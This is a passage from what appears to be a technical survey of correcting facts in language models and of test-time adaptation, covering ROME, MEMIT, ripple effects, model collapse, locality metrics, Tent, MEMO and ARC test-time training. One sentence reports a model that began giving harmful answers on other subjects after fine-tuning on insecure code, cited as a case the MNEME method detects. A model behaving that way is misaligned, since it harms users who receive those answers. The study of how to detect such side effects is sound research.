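| Varied examples | 7.8% | 44.2% |

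A maintainer who makes an urgent correction should therefore use varied examples, if only to protect earlier corrections. Part of the benefit may come from smaller weight changes, since training on the repeated statements moved the weights further. Varied examples didn't prevent other damage. After 20 facts, the model's average score on a set of mathematics, knowledge and formatting questions had fallen from 81.0% to 62.3%.

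Replaying earlier corrections is another way to add new ones incrementally. *In-Cell Learning* (2026) trained a model on six groups of facts in sequence. The model recalled an average of 12.6% of the facts without replay and 31.0% with it. The higher figure was still only about half of what training on all the groups together achieved. In a much easier test in *Forgetting in Language Models*, replaying self-generated examples completely prevented a tiny network from forgetting four simple tasks, such as adding and sorting digits.

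Adding corrections in small groups may not be enough either. *Multiplicative Orthogonal Sequential Editing for Language Models* (2026) reports that earlier editors damaged models more when they made ten edits at each step than when they made one. Its ten-edit test ran for 500 steps, or 5,000 edits in total, and the larger total may explain some of the damage. Editors are also hard to compare because several of them can't change exactly one fact per step, as *Norm Anchors Make Model Edits Last* (2026) points out.

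For locate-then-edit methods, there is an exact solution. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit*, found that MEMIT and AlphaEdit broke down after about 2,000 CounterFact edits in sequence, while editing everything in one batch still worked at 10,000. They derived an update that adds one edit at a time and gives the same weights as the batch. With equal weight on old and new facts, it simplifies to

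W′ = W + (v − Wk)kᵀA⁻¹,

where k is the new fact's key, v is the wanted value, and A is the sum of kkᵀ over the protected old keys and all the edits so far, including the new one. The maintainer needs to store only W and A, although rounding errors can build up over a long sequence. The formula works because the layer's output is linear in its weights and the wanted values are fixed in advance. Fine-tuning changes a whole network's predictions, which are not linear in the weights, so it has no equivalent shortcut.

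## What a successful edit leaves unrepaired

A correction can pass the usual reliability test and still fail when someone uses the model. For example, a model fine-tuned to answer "Andy Burnham" when asked for the UK's prime minister may pass because the test supplied part of that answer.

### Writing the whole answer unaided

Many editing papers test edits with teacher forcing, which supplies the correct earlier tokens. If the correct answer is "Andy Burnham" and takes two tokens, the test checks what the model predicts after the question, then adds "Andy", whatever the model predicted, and checks the next token. A model that would begin with "Keir" might well predict "Burnham" after "Andy". It would then score 50%, although a user would read "Keir Starmer". The test also stops after two tokens, so a model that would write "Andy Burnham Andy Burnham Andy Burnham" scores 100%.

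In *The Mirage of Model Editing*, Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025) measured how much this help matters. They collected 19,249 questions from three public question sets and edited only those a model had got wrong, using the true answers, so these were real corrections. Each edit started from the original weights. Six editing methods averaged about 96% under the older test, but the average fell to 38.5% when Llama-2-7B-Chat had to write its answers unaided. Two methods that store edits outside the original weights scored only 1% and 22%, which lowered the average. Fine-tuning scored 61%, ROME 59% and MEMIT 55%.

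Average success over three models also fell from 96% to 44% on ZsRE and from 97% to 56% on CounterFact, so the new questions were not the main cause. To find the main cause, the researchers changed the test one step at a time, using Llama-3-8B and 3,000 of their questions.

| Test, each row adding one change | Fine-tuning | ROME | MEMIT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older test | 100% | 98.5% | 96.5% |
| Instructions added to the prompt | 93.7% | 93.0% | 90.7% |
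| No teacher forcing | 80.0% | 85.1% | 78.6% |
| A language model judges the whole answer | 75.1% | 78.3% | 70.4% |
| No cut at the length of the right answer | 52.8% | 55.6% | 52.9% |

The last change lowered the scores most. Asked who won the first Nobel Prize in physics, one edited model wrote "Wilhelm Conrad Röntgen" over and over. Another answer began correctly with "April 1st" but continued with "ends at noon on April 2nd". The repetition is less serious, since a user would still learn the right name.

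Without instructions in the prompt, the fine-tuned model scored 100% when the test cut the model's answers short and 20% when it didn't. Perhaps the training example ended with the answer, so the model wasn't taught to stop there. If so, adding an end marker to the example might fix much of the problem, but Yang and colleagues did not test any remedies.

A correction may also fail when the model is given a sentence to complete instead of a question. Gupta, Rao and Anumanchipalli (2024), in *Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting*, edited answers to ZsRE questions such as "Who was the architect of Villa Kampen?" and then prompted the model with "The architect of Villa Kampen is". Even after successful edits, the model failed to produce the new answer about 70% of the time.

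### Facts that follow from the edit

In *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models*, Cohen, Biran and colleagues (2023) define ripple effects as all the other facts that a model must add, change or delete to match the world after an edit. For example, if an edit changes Lionel Messi's team to Inter Miami, the model must also update his league and his country of residence. Similarly, if an edit changes the UK's prime minister, the answer to "Where was the UK's prime minister born?" changes too.

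A gradient step has no obvious way to make these changes. Training on "Andy Burnham" raises the probability of that name, and the gradient kernel can also raise it for related questions. But the right answer to the birthplace question is a place that isn't in the training example, so the model has to combine the new fact with what it has already learned about Burnham. *Why Does New Knowledge Create Messy Ripple Effects in LLMs?* (2024) relates the success of ripple effects to the similarity between the gradients of the edited fact and the implied one.

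Cohen and colleagues built a test set from 2,000 recent facts and 2,000 false ones. One edit gives the musician Prince an extra brother, Nicholas Carminowe. The test questions cover several kinds of consequence:

- Logical consequences: Carminowe's siblings now include Prince.
- Two-step questions through the new answer: the professions of Prince's siblings now include Carminowe's.
- Two-step questions through the subject: the siblings of the founder of Paisley Park Records, who was Prince, now include Carminowe.
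- Other names: Prince Roger Nelson has the same new brother.
- Facts that stay the same: Tyka Nelson is still Prince's sister, and his mother is the same person.

These results are for GPT-2 XL and include only edits that worked and questions for which the model already knew the necessary facts.

| Questions answered correctly | MEND | ROME | MEMIT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logical consequences | 39.1% | 26.5% | 29.0% |
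| Two steps, through the new answer | 17.0% | 37.9% | 35.3% |
| Two steps, through the subject | 13.6% | 37.7% | 39.1% |
| Other facts about the subject that should stay the same | 34.4% | 37.6% | 39.1% |

All three methods also damaged most of the unrelated facts about the subject. This is unsurprising for ROME, which changes a layer's output at the subject's name regardless of the rest of the sentence. Edits did carry over to other names for the subject, with at least 86.8% success in every test.

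Cohen and colleagues also tried putting the new fact in the prompt, after the words "Imagine that", without changing the weights. Averaged over the kinds of question, this beat ROME by 29 points on the 7-billion-weight LLaMA and by more than 10 on the 20-billion-weight GPT-NeoX. Even with this method, GPT-3 got only about a third of the logical consequences right for recent facts, partly because it often declined to answer.

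Models seem especially likely to miss the logical consequences of a correction when its subject is famous. After ROME edits to GPT-J, the model got 53.8% of logical consequences right for randomly chosen subjects but only 5.5% for popular ones. Consequences that take more reasoning steps are also harder, according to *RIPPLECOT* (2024), which adds worked reasoning to the prompt. *ChainEdit* (2025) instead uses logical rules to extend an edit to the facts that follow from it.

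*Fundamental Problems With Model Editing* (Hase, Hofweber and colleagues, 2024) tested fine-tuning, which Cohen and colleagues did not. Hase and colleagues trained a small language model on sentences about an artificial world where, for instance, a person's school affects their likely occupation, then used LoRA to change single facts. By the usual measures, reliability and locality were almost perfect: the model gave the new answer 100% of the time, and accuracy on questions about other people fell by no more than one percentage point. But where the new fact should have changed the answer to another question about the same person, the model gave the expected new answer only 1% of the time.

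### Collapse after one edit or many

Sometimes a single edit destroys the model's ability to write. In *The Butterfly Effect of Model Editing*, Yang, Sun and colleagues (2024) used ROME to make CounterFact edits one at a time, always starting from the original model. After each edit they measured perplexity, which is e raised to the average loss per token, on 50 ordinary sentences. The unedited GPT-J had a perplexity of 50. They counted a perplexity above 1,000 as collapse, and found 77 edits that caused it in GPT-2 XL, 85 in GPT-J (about one CounterFact edit in 260) and 21 in Llama-2-7B.

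The worst edit raised GPT-J's perplexity to 184,000. A model that gave each of GPT-J's roughly 50,000 tokens the same probability would score about 50,000, so the edited model did worse than random guessing. GPT-J's accuracy at predicting the last word of a passage fell from 61% to zero.

In the two GPT models, the subject of most harmful edits was a single common word, such as "Minecraft" or "Canada", at the start of the prompt. In Llama-2, the subject usually ended in a full stop, as in "Call Cobbs, Jr." Edits that collapsed Llama-2 also changed its weights much more than edits that left it stable.

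This could happen because ROME's update divides by kᵀC⁻¹k. That quantity is always positive if both copies of k are the same, but ROME's original code used keys inconsistently. If one k comes from prompts with random openings and the other from a prompt without them, the quantity can be close to zero, which makes the update enormous. A subject at the very start of a prompt would probably be most affected, because adding an opening changes its position and gives it a context it otherwise lacks. The 2025 study of unaided answers switched to a revised version because of the inconsistent keys. With the revised version, Yang and colleagues found only minor side effects from single edits.

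Fine-tuning has a different problem. The 2024 study of collapse also tested 107 consecutive edits to Llama-2-7B, using either ordinary CounterFact records or the 107 records that had each made at least one model collapse. The model's perplexity was 37 before editing, and the table gives its perplexity after the last edit.

| Method | Ordinary edits | Harmful edits |
|---|---|---|
| Constrained fine-tuning | 2,170 | 2,120 |
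| MEND | 44,600 | 40,700 |
| ROME | 37.5 | 119 billion |
| MEMIT | 99.8 | 68,500 |

Constrained fine-tuning did about the same damage with either set, so a maintainer using it would gain little from avoiding certain subjects and should focus more on the number of edits and the size of each update.

Gupta and colleagues saw the same contrast over sequences of 1,000 edits. New ROME edits kept working almost perfectly until some point between the 100th and the 1,000th, when a single edit made the model forget nearly all the earlier ones and fail standard language tests. These "disabling edits" moved the layer's weights about 400 times as far as normal edits did. Scores on neighbouring facts and language tests had already been declining gradually before the disabling edit. Constrained fine-tuning never failed this suddenly, but the model forgot earlier edits so quickly that only a handful worked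 at any time.

The results in *Circuit-Diff* (Friedman and Song, 2026) make a single edit look almost harmless by comparison. Friedman and Song used MEMIT to make 20 separate CounterFact edits to Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model, and report that one edit left the model's overall loss essentially unchanged. They also trained a second network on the original model to approximate its feed-forward layers with features people can interpret. This network approximated the edited model much less well on the edited prompt and its rephrasings, but about as well as before on neighbouring subjects.

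The two findings are compatible. If one edit in 260 causes collapse, a random sample of 20 edits has about a 93% chance of including none that do. The single-edit collapses also occurred with ROME, while Friedman and Song used MEMIT.

An unchanged overall loss is also weak evidence that nothing else has gone wrong. Suppose an edit raises the loss by 5 on one token in every 100,000 and leaves the rest unchanged. The average loss rises by only 0.00005, even if the affected tokens are the names of other government ministers.

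Locality tests can miss severe damage to a model. One ROME edit changed the maker of Motion, an Apple product, to Microsoft. It raised GPT-2 XL's perplexity from 68 to 6,275, yet the model got a perfect locality score. Another edit left perplexity unchanged but scored zero on locality. A maintainer should therefore check both perplexity on ordinary text and facts close to the correction. The perplexity check is quick, since Yang and colleagues needed only 50 sentences to detect collapse.

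### Comparing the model with its earlier self

Another problem with locality tests, which Liu and colleagues point out, is that a model can word the expected answer differently, as with "MIT" and "Massachusetts Institute of Technology". Even when the unedited Llama-3-8B agreed with the dataset on a ZsRE question, its answer matched the expected wording exactly only 0.5% of the time.

Teacher forcing adds another error because it gives the model the earlier tokens of the reference answer. After "Massachusetts", a model may predict "Institute of Technology" whatever the question was. With teacher forcing, the unedited Llama-3 scored 40.6% on questions where its own answer matched the dataset's and 37.6% where it didn't, so the score hardly depended on whether the model could answer the question correctly. The score can even rise after editing, and 2,000 MEMIT edits raised it from 38.6% to 43.3%.

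Because KL divergence is hard to interpret, Liu and colleagues also propose top-k overlap as a way to compare the edited model with the original. For each unrelated question, take the k most probable next tokens before and after the edit, and calculate

overlap = (number of tokens on both lists) / k.

If k is 5 and four tokens appear on both lists, the overlap is 80%. If k is 1, the measure is the share of questions whose most probable next token stays the same.

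Varying MEMIT's penalty for disturbing old facts by a factor of 10,000 kept the usual CounterFact neighbour score between 87.1% and 89.7%, while top-1 overlap ranged from 74.1% to 95.4%. This comparison somewhat favours top-1 overlap, because both it and the penalty concern how much the model changes. More convincing evidence comes from using each measure to rank ten editing methods on ZsRE and on CounterFact. The correlation between the two rankings, which equals 1 when they are identical, was 0.97 for top-1 overlap, but 0.28 and −0.09 for the usual scores.

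Changing the measure can reverse the ranking of two editing methods. On ZsRE, AlphaEdit scored 45.3% under teacher forcing and MEMIT scored 43.3%, but AlphaEdit kept the same top token on only 32.6% of unrelated questions, compared with 46.0% for MEMIT.

Top-k overlap compares only the first token after the question. It would miss a change from "Andy Burnham" to "Andy Murray", and could count a harmless change from "Paris" to "The capital is Paris" as damage. It also can't distinguish ripple effects from collateral change. The model's answer about the prime minister's birthplace should change after the correction, so including that question in a locality test would penalise a correct answer.

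### Looking for side effects nobody expected

All these tests depend on someone choosing the right questions. MNEME, which Kassem, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *REVIVING YOUR MNEME*, introduced, looks for side effects without a list of questions. It compares the internal features of a model before and after an update:

1. Run both versions on the same general text and record their internal vectors at one middle layer.
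2. Train another network to reconstruct both sets of vectors from a shared list of roughly 100,000 features, using only about 100 at a time.
3. For each feature, find the multiplier that best accounts for its contribution in each version. If the multiplier falls from 1.0 to 0.2, the update has weakened that feature.
4. Have a language model describe the texts that activate each feature most strongly, then group the descriptions into subjects such as religion or chemistry.

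The researchers first tried MNEME on three models trained to remove dangerous knowledge about biology, chemistry and computer security. It was 92% to 98% accurate at predicting which subjects on a general knowledge exam the models had become worse at. They also tried it on a model that had started giving harmful answers on other subjects after fine-tuning on insecure code. MNEME found 68% of the harmful behaviours, compared with 28% for GPT-4o's predictions from a description of the training. But GPT-4o did slightly better at predicting the side effects of ordinary instruction training (94.1% compared with 92.9%). MNEME seems most useful when the side effects are hard to predict from such a description.

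The method's false alarm rate is less clear. In the insecure-code test, its precision was 100% and its accuracy equalled the share of side effects it found. That would happen if every item in the test were a real side effect, in which case false alarms would be impossible.

Kassem and colleagues did not try MNEME on single-fact corrections. Its second step used about 200 million tokens of text for each comparison, which is a lot to process for one changed answer, and general text may rarely mention the corrected fact. Friedman and Song instead compare features on the edited prompt. After they edited a model to place the Eiffel Tower in Rome instead of Paris, features associated with the Louvre and the French Revolution disappeared, and features associated with Roman mythology and the popes appeared. Across 500 edits, 94% of the features active after an edit initially counted as new. Ignoring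 changes no larger than those on neighbouring prompts reduced this to 14%. The method can show what else an edit changes inside the model, but only on the prompts that someone tests.

### Does one example determine what else should change?

Some of the changes in the Eiffel Tower example may be appropriate. If the tower were in Rome, people nearby would probably speak Italian, but would a different engineer have built it? Hase and colleagues argue that the usual form of a correction can't settle such questions. Their argument can be put in four steps:

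1. An edit should do more than change one output. The model should also revise its other answers as a rational person would after learning the new fact.
2. What a rational person concludes depends on their other beliefs, on which explanation of the new fact seems most likely, and on where the information came from.
3. A training example with one question and one answer contains none of this.
4. Therefore, the example does not determine which other answers should change.

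Suppose someone learns from a reliable source that Barack Obama and Justin Trudeau are compatriots. Both could be American, both Canadian, or both from a third country, and the new fact alone doesn't determine which. Similarly, the correction naming Burnham as prime minister doesn't include when he took office, so it leaves open who was prime minister in January 2026. The right answer is still Keir Starmer, but the maintainer's correction includes nothing to preserve it.

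Hase and colleagues also doubt that a few gradient steps would find the right revisions, even if everyone agreed on what those were. Language models learn to predict text from fixed collections, which doesn't obviously teach them to revise beliefs when the world changes. But Hase and colleagues cite evidence that models sometimes learn more from reliable sources than from unreliable ones during fine-tuning, so models may already have some ability of this kind.

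One can reply that the missing background can be specified, and Hase and colleagues do this themselves in their artificial world. They use a Bayesian model, which calculates how probabilities should change in response to evidence. It counts the sentences in the training text to learn how likely each person is to have attended each school, and how likely each school's graduates are to have each occupation. An edit counts as 1,000 extra sentences, or as just enough to make the new fact at least 95% probable. The probability of an occupation is then

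p(occupation) = Σ p(occupation | school) × p(school),

where the sum runs over all schools. Suppose 90% of one school's graduates are politicians, compared with 20% of another's. If an edit makes it 95% likely that someone attended the first school and 5% likely that they attended the second, the probability that they are a politician is 0.95 × 0.9 + 0.05 × 0.2 = 0.865. The correct revision is now definite, and the fine-tuned model still almost never made it.

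This reply shows that uncertainty about the right answer isn't the only reason edits fail to spread. But the 1% figure may exaggerate the failure. The language model had only 83 million weights, and it could have memorised each person's occupation without learning how occupations depend on schools. Hase and colleagues accept that a larger model might do better. The formula also leaves out any sentence that directly states the person's occupation. Someone who had read ten sentences calling a woman a film producer might reasonably still believe them after learning that she went to a different school.

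The original argument therefore still applies to real corrections, because somebody has to choose the background assumptions. Even experts might disagree about how likely a newly discovered vertebrate is to be venomous. But many ripple effects don't depend on such a choice. If Nicholas Carminowe is Prince's brother, then Prince is his sibling, whatever else is true. After editing with ROME, GPT-2 XL got nearly three quarters of these logical consequences wrong, and those errors can't be attributed to ambiguity about the right answer.

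A maintainer can remove much of the remaining ambiguity by listing other questions, marking which answers should change and which should not, then training on some of the questions and testing on the rest. For the prime minister, the list might include who preceded Burnham, when Burnham took office, and who held the job in January 2026.

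## Test-time adaptation makes temporary updates for each input

Unlike a correction, test-time adaptation uses no label. It usually aims to improve a model's performance on data that differs from its training data, such as photographs taken in fog, rather than to change one particular answer.

Test-time adaptation has no correct answer to train on, so it must use a loss that doesn't require one. Three methods for image classifiers, published between 2019 and 2021, introduced losses that later work built on.

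### Test-time training

Sun, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Test-Time Training with Self-Supervision for Generalization under Distribution Shifts*, gave an image classifier a second task, which was to tell how far a picture had been rotated. A program can rotate any picture and record the angle, so this task needs no human labels. The method works as follows:

1. Before deployment, train the network on both tasks. The early layers serve both, and each task has its own final layers.
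2. When a new image arrives, make a batch of randomly cropped and flipped copies and rotate them by 0, 90, 180 or 270 degrees.
3. Take a gradient step that reduces the loss on predicting the angle, changing only the shared layers. Do this ten times at a learning rate of 0.001, with a new batch each time.
4. Classify the original image, then discard the update.

As with influence functions, the effect depends on the inner product of two gradients, here those of the rotation loss and the classification loss. If it is positive, a small gradient step on the rotation loss also lowers the classification loss, without using the correct class. Sun and colleagues proved a version of this for a simplified model, and the results on video frames fit the same explanation. Test-time training raised accuracy on dogs from 15.5% to 21.6% but made no difference for aeroplanes, where the rotation task is less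 meaningful. Average accuracy over seven classes rose from 42.4% to 45.2%.

An online version of the method takes one step per image and keeps the update. It often did much better on long runs of images with the same kind of damage, because what the network learned from one blurred photograph also helped with the next.

### Tent

Test-time training requires a network that has already learned the rotation task. Wang, Shelhamer and colleagues (2020), in *Tent*, removed that requirement by making the model more confident in its own predictions. Their loss is the entropy,

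H = −Σ p(y) log p(y),

which is zero when one class has all the probability and largest when every class is equally likely.

Tent changes only the normalisation layers, which keep the numbers inside the network on a standard scale. Such a layer turns each input x into γ(x − μ)/σ + β, where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation, and γ and β are trained weights. These make up less than 1% of the network. For each batch of images, Tent does the following:

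1. Recalculate μ and σ from the batch instead of using the values from training.
2. Predict the class of every image.
3. Take one gradient step on γ and β to lower the average entropy.
4. Keep the new values for the next batch.

The learning rate was 0.00025 for ImageNet, with 64 images per batch, and 0.001 for smaller datasets, with 128.

On badly corrupted CIFAR-10 photographs, the error rate fell from 40.8% to 14.3%, but recalculating μ and σ without any gradient steps had already lowered it to 17.3%. When Wang and colleagues adapted a network trained on handwritten digits to photographs of house numbers, the method instead raised the error rate from 71.3% to 79.8%.

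When the model is wrong, minimizing entropy can reinforce its mistake. Suppose again that "Starmer" has a logit of 5 and "Burnham" a logit of 3. If s is the gap between the logits and p is the probability of "Starmer", the derivative of the entropy with respect to s is −s p(1 − p), or about −0.21. A small gradient step to reduce entropy on this question alone widens the gap and makes the model more certain of "Starmer". Tent can still correct some mistakes because all the images in a batch share γ and β, so updates based on confident predictions may move an uncertain one to the right side of the decision boundary.

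### MEMO

With only one image, there is no batch to learn from. Zhang, Levine and Finn (2021), in *MEMO*, solved this by making altered copies of the image:

1. Make 32 or 64 copies, changing each at random, for example in colour or position.
2. Average the model's predictions over all the copies.
3. Take one gradient step on all the weights to lower the entropy of that average.
4. Predict the class of the original image, then restore the old weights.

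The learning rate was 0.005 for a small ResNet on CIFAR-10 and 0.00025 for ResNet-50 on ImageNet.

Averaging the predictions before computing entropy penalizes disagreement between copies. Suppose the model gives "bird" a probability of 0.9 on one copy and 0.1 on another, with the rest going to "plane". Each prediction has an entropy of only 0.33, so Tent's loss is low even though the predictions contradict each other. Their average is 0.5 for each class, which has the highest possible entropy for two classes, 0.69. To lower it, the model must give the same answer for both copies.

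MEMO reduced ResNet-50's error rate on a set of drawings, sculptures and other renditions of ImageNet objects from 63.9% to 58.8%. Averaging the predictions over the copies, without changing any weights, reduced it to 61.3%. MEMO helped ResNet-50 much less on the natural adversarial examples, the hard photographs whose predictions Sinitsin and colleagues edited using the true labels. ResNet-50 got essentially all of them wrong before adaptation and 99.1% wrong afterwards. On the same photographs, MEMO reduced the error rate of a larger network, pretrained on billions of Instagram pictures, from 54.9% to 43.2%. So adaptation without labels works better when the model already has much of the knowledge it needs.

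### What a reset protects

Once the program restores the old weights, every later input gets the same answer it would have got without the update, so collateral changes can't build up, however badly one update goes. No learning rate guarantees this if the correction is kept.

The temporary update can still change a right answer to a wrong one, and the reset doesn't prevent this. The reset also discards any useful updates. In tests by Zhang and colleagues, Tent reduced ResNet-50's error rate on the same renditions by 2.9 percentage points when it reset after every batch, and by 6.2 points when it kept its updates.

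### Collapse without resets

That advantage can disappear over a longer run. Press, Schneider and colleagues (2023), in *RDumb*, built a test of 7.5 million images in which one kind of corruption gradually gives way to another, as fog might turn to rain. They say a method has collapsed when its accuracy falls below the original model's. The table gives average accuracy for ResNet-50. ETA is a version of Tent that skips uncertain predictions and those that resemble the average of earlier ones.

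| Method | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 34.1% | 17.3% | 1.5% |
| Recalculated μ and σ only | 42.6% | 27.9% | 6.8% |
| Tent | 3.9% | 1.4% | 0.5% |
| ETA | 41.4% | 1.1% | 0.2% |
| ETA, reset every 1,000 steps | 49.3% | 38.9% | 9.6% |

Periodic resets, which the paper calls RDumb, beat every other method tested, including several designed to prevent collapse. Recalculating μ and σ also avoided collapse, because it starts afresh with every batch. *When and Where to Reset Matters for Long-Term Test-Time Adaptation* (Lim, Hwang and Lee, 2026) reran ETA and reported 19.0% on the medium test instead of 1.1%, still less than half of ETA's score with resets.

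Resets work because the model adapts quickly and its accuracy decays slowly. ETA reached its best accuracy on a new kind of corruption after about 200 steps, so resetting every 1,000 steps wastes little time. In a shorter test, accuracy varied little between resets every 500 steps (46.0%), 1,000 steps (46.7%) and 2,000 steps (46.4%). It fell to 42.1% with resets every 125 steps, which left too little time to adapt.

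A model's accuracy can collapse while its loss keeps falling. Press and colleagues reproduced this with a classifier that has two inputs, one that separates the classes and one that is mostly noise. Entropy minimisation first gave more weight to the useful input, and accuracy rose. But large weights on the noisy input also produce confident predictions, so when the noise was strong enough, training continued past the best weights to others with lower entropy and much lower accuracy. In ResNet-50, the weights grew noticeably only after accuracy had collapsed, so monitoring their size would not give early warning.

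Tent did not collapse on corrupted CIFAR-10 images even after 100 million of them, but some newer methods still fail on the harder ImageNet test. Lim and colleagues found that a 2024 method averaged 0.9% accuracy on the hard version of that test, below the unadapted model's 1.3%.

Accuracy drops after each full reset until the model has adapted again. *Rethinking the Teacher-Student Framework for Test-Time Adaptation* (2026) criticises RDumb for this instability. Lim and colleagues instead reset only the layers nearest the output, and only when the model's predictions become more concentrated on a few classes than they have recently been. They added these resets and a penalty that preserves important weights to ROID, a method that keeps mixing the original weights back in. Accuracy on the hard test rose from 12.5% to 22.2%, compared with 15.4% for ROID with periodic resets.

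### Choosing a learning rate without labels

Test-time adaptation usually has no right answer to check after each step, so someone has to choose the learning rate and the number of steps in advance. *If your data distribution shifts, use self-learning* (2021) found that for every method it studied, final performance depended crucially on the learning rate and the number of passes over the data.

Language models are also sensitive to the learning rate. *Test-Time Adaptation with Perturbation Consistency Learning* (2023) adapted a small multilingual question-answering model. Low rates had no apparent effect. Higher rates helped up to a point, but beyond that performance fell rapidly, and it fell fastest with Tent.

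Choosing the settings that give the lowest entropy requires no labels, but it can favour settings that cause collapse, because a collapsed model is very confident. *Realistic Evaluation of Test-Time Adaptation Algorithms* (2024) found that Tent averaged 16.4% accuracy when its settings were chosen this way, compared with 48.3% when labels guided the choice. MEMO, which resets after every image, scored between 47.3% and 48.9% under every selection rule. Resetting therefore also makes a poor choice of learning rate less harmful.

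### Language models trained on similar texts

A language model can adapt to an input by training on related text. Hardt and Sun (2023) did this in *Test-Time Training on Nearest Neighbors for Large Language Models*, using the Pile, a large public collection of text. For each test passage, they found the 50 most similar texts and took one gradient step on each, or several if the text was too long to fit into the model at once. They trained all the weights with the usual next-token prediction loss. They then measured how well the model predicted the passage and reset the weights.

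This reduced bits per byte, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, by about 20%. For a small GPT-2 that had seen little code in training, the reduction on code was more than 60%. Most of the gain came from the first 20 texts. Starting with the most similar text worked better than ending with it, although one might expect the later steps to overwrite what the model had just learned.

Hardt and Sun also tried putting the similar texts in the prompt, which helped little overall. This is weak evidence against using prompts with today's models, because GPT-2 could process only about a thousand tokens at a time and was not trained to use retrieved text.

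Zhou, Lindqvist and Li (2025), in *Reproducibility Report*, confirmed the main result with 20 texts per passage. They used learning rates of 2 × 10⁻⁵ for the smallest model and 5 × 10⁻⁶ for the others. They found that the method also helped a newer reasoning model with 1.5 billion weights, but the method was slow on their hardware. The smallest GPT-2 took 13 seconds per Wikipedia passage and more than 12 minutes per book, and the reasoning model took about two minutes per mathematics passage.

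Unlike Tent, this method can bring in new facts. If the collection includes a report of Burnham's appointment, training on that report could make "Burnham" more likely. However, these experiments measured how well the models predicted text, and a model can improve at that without answering the question correctly.

A more recent method, *Test-Time Training with Next-Token Prediction* (Ouyang, Cai and Hu, 2026), learns from the prompt itself. It updates a small set of temporary weights as the model reads, using the model's own internal state at the next token as the target. This raised the average scores of four models with 0.6 to 8 billion weights by 2.9 to 4.1 points on RULER, a set of tests with long prompts. The update helps the model use what is in the prompt, but it can't supply a fact that the prompt leaves out.

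### Training on a puzzle's own examples

Test-time training has been especially successful on the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), a set of coloured-grid puzzles. Each puzzle shows two to seven pairs of grids that follow a hidden rule, and the solver must apply the rule to a new grid. The example pairs include their answers, so the model can train on labelled data without seeing the answer for the new grid.

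Akyürek, Damani and colleagues (2024), in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Test-Time Training for Few-Shot Learning*, used this procedure:

1. Take one example pair out and treat it as the question, leaving the others in the prompt. Repeat this for every pair.
2. Rotate, flip and recolour the grids to make up to 250 training puzzles.
3. Train a new set of LoRA weights on them for two passes, at a learning rate of 10⁻⁴ for a model with eight billion weights.
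4. Solve several rotated and reordered versions of the real puzzle, turn the answers back, and submit the two most common.
5. Start the next puzzle with new LoRA weights.

Together, the training and the voting raised accuracy on 400 public puzzles from 18.3% to 47.1%. The same procedure reached 53.0% with another team's model, and about 62% when combined with a system that writes programs to solve the puzzles. People average 60.2%. The combined system scored 47.5% on a hidden set of puzzles.

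In a smaller test, the model solved 38% fewer puzzles when it trained on each pair separately, without the others in the prompt. Using one set of LoRA weights for all the puzzles, instead of training a new set for each, reduced the number solved by 24%. ARC puzzles look alike but follow different rules, so they may have required conflicting changes to the shared weights.

On BIG-Bench Hard, a set of language and reasoning tasks, training on ten examples per task raised accuracy from 50.5% to 57.8%. Sharing one set of LoRA weights across tasks helped there, presumably because the written instructions make the tasks easy to tell apart. A few tasks got worse, including evaluating logical expressions, where accuracy fell from 85.7% to 80.4%.

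The procedure took about 12 hours for 100 ARC puzzles on one A100 graphics processor, or about seven minutes per puzzle. That may be acceptable for a hard puzzle, but it is too slow for a simple question about who is prime minister. *ARC Prize 2024* (2024), a report on that year's ARC competition, described test-time training as a dominant approach among language-model entries and predicted that it would become the main way for such systems to handle unfamiliar tasks. Systems can also do well on these puzzles without test-time training. OpenAI's o3, a general reasoning model, scored 82.8% in the comparison by Akyürek and colleagues.

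### One wrong answer, three remedies

Suppose a model still answers "Keir Starmer" and the maintainer can correct the weights permanently, update them temporarily for each relevant question, or put a note in the prompt. We can roughly estimate the computation each option requires. For a model with N weights, reading one token takes about 2N arithmetic operations, and training on one takes about 6N. Assume that the question and answer together have 20 tokens, the question alone has 10, and the note has 12. Assume also that a labelled update takes ten steps and an unlabelled update takes one, as in Tent.

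| Remedy | Extra operations | Effect on other questions | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kept correction | 1,200N, once | Collateral change | Damage builds up with later corrections |
| Discarded update, no label | 60N per question | None after the reset | "Starmer" becomes more likely |
| Discarded update with the right answer | 1,200N per question | None after the reset | The program fails to recognise a rewording |
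| Note in the prompt | 24N per question | None where the note is absent | The model ignores the note, or someone leaves it out |

By this estimate, after 50 questions the note has used as much computation as the kept correction. But an ordinary exchange of 500 tokens takes about 1,000N operations, and the note adds only 2.4% to that. Computation is therefore a weak reason to prefer the kept correction, which also needs testing for side effects.

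Discarding the update with the right answer protects other questions only if the program can tell which questions need it. If the program applied the update to every question, each answer would come from the same altered weights that a kept correction produces, with the same collateral change. To apply it selectively, the program must match each question against a stored list, as a lookup table does. When it finds a match, it could add the note instead, using a fiftieth of the computation.

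For a single outdated fact, a note in the prompt is usually the better temporary remedy. In Cohen and colleagues' experiments, models inferred the consequences of a new fact better when it was in the prompt than when it was edited into their weights. Saving the correction in the weights makes more sense when other people will run the model without the maintainer's prompt. Temporary updates are more useful when each input brings something new to learn from, such as an unfamiliar kind of image damage or a puzzle with its own worked examples.
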